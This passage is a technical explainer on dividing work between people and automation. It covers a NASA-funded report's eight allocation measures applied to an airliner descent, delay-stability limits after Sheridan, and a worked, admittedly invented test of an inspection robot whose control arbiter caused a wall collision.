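Pritchett, Kim and Feigh proposed eight measures for judging how a design divides work between people and automation. Eric Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, the final report of a NASA-funded project that ran from 2006 to 2010, defines the measures and applies them to an airliner's descent.

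| Measure | What the tester counts |
|---|---|
| Workload | Actions the work demands of the person, how long they take, and how long they exceed her capacity |
| Coherence | The share of functions that belong wholly to one party |
| Mismatch of authority and responsibility | Functions that the automation performs but the person answers for, and the checks this forces on her |
| Interruption | Times the automation breaks into a task such as a checklist |
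| Operation outside the automation's limits | Time during which the automation cannot meet its targets, for example when the aircraft is over 400 feet from its planned profile |
| Human adaptation | Whether the division of work still suits a person who has time only for essentials |
| Stability of the work environment | The share of actions whose nature or timing the person could not predict |
| Mission performance | Thrust used, time to land and air traffic restrictions broken |

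On paper, a designer can calculate coherence and the number of mismatches, and roughly count workload. The other measures require a simulation or a real operation. Human adaptation is the least exact measure, because the modeller judges it by comparing the actions a design requires with three patterns of behaviour. An *opportunistic* pilot responds only to immediate needs, a *tactical* one follows a routine scan of the instruments, and a *strategic* one looks ahead.

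### Two of the measures in a descent to Los Angeles

The study simulated a Boeing 747-400 descending from 31,000 feet into Los Angeles. The pilot was simulated as well. It compared four ways of dividing the work:

1. **Highly automated:** the automation receives the controller's instructions and manages both route and descent.
2. **Mostly automated:** the pilot receives the instructions and programs them into the flight computer.
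3. **Mixed:** the pilot sets targets for altitude and speed, and the computer follows the route.
4. **Mostly manual:** the pilot sets targets for heading, altitude and speed, and the autopilot flies to them.

The 360 runs included late permission to descend, unexpected changes of route and strong tailwinds. They also varied the pilot's pattern of behaviour and the number of tasks the pilot could handle at once.

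The researchers arranged the work as a hierarchy of 21 functions: two goals, three priorities, six general functions and ten detailed ones, such as controlling airspeed. Coherence is the share of these functions in which all the work belongs to one party. In the highly automated version, that is true of all ten detailed functions and four of the general ones, so coherence is 14/21, or 67 percent. When the pilot takes over the radio, all the communication work belongs to the pilot, and coherence rises to 15/21, or 71 percent.

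The number of mismatches comes from the ten detailed functions. In the highly automated version, the automation manages the vertical profile, the waypoints and communication, while the pilot is responsible for all three.

| Division of work | Coherence | Mismatches | Pilot's actions per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 67% | 3 | 543 |
| Mostly automated | 71% | 2 | 544 |
| Mixed | 67% | 1 | 902 |
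| Mostly manual | 76% | 0 | 773 |

(The last column is an average for a pilot with no practical limit on simultaneous tasks.)

The mixed version required the most work because the pilot had to set some targets and also monitor the computer. Automating part of a job can leave a person busier than automating none of it. The differences in coherence are less impressive, since each function accounts for nearly 5 percentage points and the best and worst scores are only two functions apart. A modeller who drew the hierarchy differently would also get different percentages. Eric Johnson accepts this and uses the figures only to compare divisions of work within one model.

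The mostly manual version has zero mismatches only because the study assumes that a certified autopilot is responsible for heading, airspeed and vertical speed. Under the rule that the pilot in command is responsible for the whole flight, those three functions are also mismatches, and the counts become 6, 5, 4 and 3. The ranking stays the same, but every version then has mismatches.

Each mismatch requires the pilot to check on the automation. The simulated pilot dropped these checks when it had too much to do, which is when a real pilot might need them most. This result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that real pilots would drop the checks, because the researchers had given most monitoring a low priority in the model.

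### Measuring the conflict itself

The eight measures address conflict only as part of coherence, where a simulation can count how often two parties try to set the same variable. But the parties may set it to the same value, and a count doesn't show how long a disagreement lasted. A mixed-initiative system needs four more measures.

The tester first records how often commands oppose each other. Commands might count as opposed when one party commands the wheels forward while the other commands a stop or reverse for at least 0.2 seconds. Without a minimum time, sensor noise would fill the log.

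The report should include the length of the longest episode as well as the total time. Six one-second episodes add up to the same total as one six-second episode, but only the six-second episode gives a trim motor or a frightened operator time to build up a dangerous command.

The time to notice runs from the start of the opposition to the first sign that the person understands it, such as naming the program's goal or pressing the correct release. Pushing harder does not count, since most of the ISAE operators fought their robot without knowing what it was doing. The result also has to include people who never notice. If four of 13 operators notice after five seconds and nine never do, an average of only those who noticed is five seconds, even though most operators missed the conflict.

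Finally, the tester counts how often control changes hands and, separately, how often one party reverses the other's change within a few seconds. The second count identifies conflicts, which the first count combines with useful handovers.

A low score on these measures can mean that the operator has given up. Once she learns that pushing has no effect, she stops, and the commands no longer oppose each other even though she cannot do her job. The tester can catch this by checking whether she finished the inspection.

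### How much delay the arrangement can bear

A designer can check on paper whether a delay will make the arrangement unstable. Sheridan (2006), in *The Possibility of Instability in NGATS Upstream Control of Flow into Airports*, modelled a controller who adjusts the flow of arriving aircraft according to the number already on the airport's surface. Any mismatch between arrivals and departures accumulates there, like water in a tank. If x is the surplus of aircraft, K the strength of the correction and T the delay before a correction takes effect, then

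x′(t) = −K·x(t − T)

With K at 1 per minute, a surplus of one aircraft cuts the flow by one aircraft a minute. The danger is that the controller keeps cutting the flow after the surplus has gone.

The limit follows from looking at a steady oscillation with angular frequency ω:

1. Because the surplus accumulates, it lags a quarter of a cycle behind the flow.
2. The delay adds a lag of ωT radians. When this reaches another quarter cycle, or π/2, the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes the same way as the error.
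3. At that frequency, ω = π/(2T), and each trip round the loop multiplies the swing by K/ω = 2KT/π.
4. The swings shrink only if this is less than 1, so the loop is stable only if KT < π/2, or about 1.57.

Sheridan's simulations are consistent with this. With a delay of one minute, the loop was stable but overshot considerably at K = 1, and it became unstable at K = 2. With a delay of 20 minutes, K must be under about 0.079 a minute for the loop to stay stable, so a surplus of ten aircraft must reduce the arrival rate by less than about 0.8 aircraft a minute.

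Stability is a low standard, since a stable loop can still swing well past its target. The note states that the loop does not overshoot when KT = 1, but its own simulation at that value overshoots. KT has to stay below 1/e, or about 0.37, to avoid any overshoot. With a 20-minute delay, K therefore has to stay below about 0.018.

The 20-minute delay is Sheridan's worst case, which assumes no prediction. If a forecast of landing times cuts the effective delay to two minutes, the limit on K rises to about 0.79.

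An arbiter that takes time to decide uses up this margin if commands have to pass through it. Its decision time A adds to the delay, and the condition becomes

K(T + A) < 1.57

If K is 0.05 per minute and the delay is 20 minutes, their product is 1.0. An arbiter that negotiates for 12 minutes raises the product to 1.6, and the loop becomes unstable even though the controller and the aircraft haven't changed. The designer can restore stability by reducing K, but this slows every correction. An arbiter that decides quickly but holds its answer until the next update has a similar, slightly weaker effect.

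For a human decision-maker, it is safer to use a response time for A that only one person in 20 exceeds. The average is the wrong figure because response times have a long tail, as Sheridan, Bürki-Cohen and Corker show with reactor crews recovering from a simulated loss of coolant. Experiments can measure the safer figure. *Human in the Loop Simulation Measures of Pilot Response Delay* describes one with aircraft simulators at NASA's Langley Research Center, for a plan in which pilots keep their own distance from other aircraft.

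A second controller can cause trouble even without delay. When Sheridan, Bürki-Cohen and Corker added an outer controller that continuously fed corrections to the inner one, the aircraft settled halfway to its commanded value. Their remedy is "move and wait", a method developed for controlling robots on the moon from Earth, where a signal's round trip takes about three seconds. The operator commands one small movement and waits for it to finish before deciding on the next. Air traffic controllers already work this way when they give a pilot a heading and let the pilot fly it. An arbiter that only chooses who steers works this way too.

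### The robot at the wall, assessed

A team wants to release the inspection robot with this arrangement (all figures are invented). When the operator marks a wall for inspection, her joystick overrides the program that keeps the robot 50 centimetres away, and a separate halt signal stops the wheels at 15 centimetres. An arbiter tracks her gaze. If she looks away from the video for two seconds, the arbiter ends the inspection and the program backs the robot off to 50 centimetres. Once she has watched the video for 15 seconds, the arbiter gives the joystick priority again.

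The team has agreed to stop the release if there is any contact with the wall, or if any operator pushes against the program for more than ten seconds and cannot explain what the program is doing.

| Stage | Check | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Who prevails at 40 centimetres? | The operator during an inspection, otherwise the program | Pass |
| Paper | Authority and responsibility | She answers for a missed crack, but the arbiter can take the wheels | One mismatch, so she needs a message at each change |
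| Paper | Delay, with commands passing through the arbiter | KT = 1.75 | Fail, then pass at 0.75 after a redesign |
| Paper | Can the halt signal prevent contact? | Yes, below 26 centimetres per second | Pass if operators approach slowly |
| Fast simulation | 10,000 inspections | No contact, top speed 12 centimetres per second | Pass |
| People | Share of time with opposed commands | 3 percent | Pass |
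| People | Pushing for over ten seconds without understanding | Four of 12 operators | **Stop** |
| People | Contact with the wall | One of 12 operators | **Stop** |

The delay check assumes that the operator drives at 10 centimetres per second when she has 20 centimetres to go, so K is 0.5 per second. The video takes 0.5 seconds, a slow operator takes 1 second to respond, and the arbiter checked her gaze for 2 seconds before passing on each command. The total delay was therefore 3.5 seconds, and multiplying it by K gives 1.75. Once the team let her commands go straight to the wheels, the delay fell to 1.5 seconds and the product to 0.75.

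For the halt signal, the team assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 0.5 metres per second squared. At speed v, the robot needs 0.3v + v² metres to stop. This distance reaches 15 centimetres at about 26 centimetres per second. The fast simulation never tested that limit, because its simulated operator always slowed near walls and let go of the stick when the robot resisted.

The real operators looked down to sketch the crack. When the arbiter ended the inspection and the robot backed away, four operators who had missed the message pushed the stick forward to stop it. Three let go after 11 to 14 seconds. The fourth was still pushing as hard as she could when the 15 seconds ended and the arbiter returned control of the wheels to her. The robot reached its top speed of 40 centimetres per second, travelled 12 centimetres before the brakes engaged, and hit the wall at about 36 centimetres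 per second.

The release should stop there, even though every component worked as specified and all 12 operators finished their inspections. Four failures in 12 are enough to reject the robot, because the true rate of prolonged, uncomprehending opposition is very probably at least 10 percent, and the team can reproduce the collision from the log. A test with 12 people could not have proved the robot safe, since even a result with no failures would have been consistent with a failure rate of about 22 percent.

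The team could cap the speed near walls at 20 centimetres per second, display the message across the video, and make the arbiter wait until the stick is back at its centre before returning control of the wheels. The team then has to repeat the tests, starting on paper with a script in which the operator is still pushing the stick when control returns, and add a simulated operator who does the same to the fast simulation.
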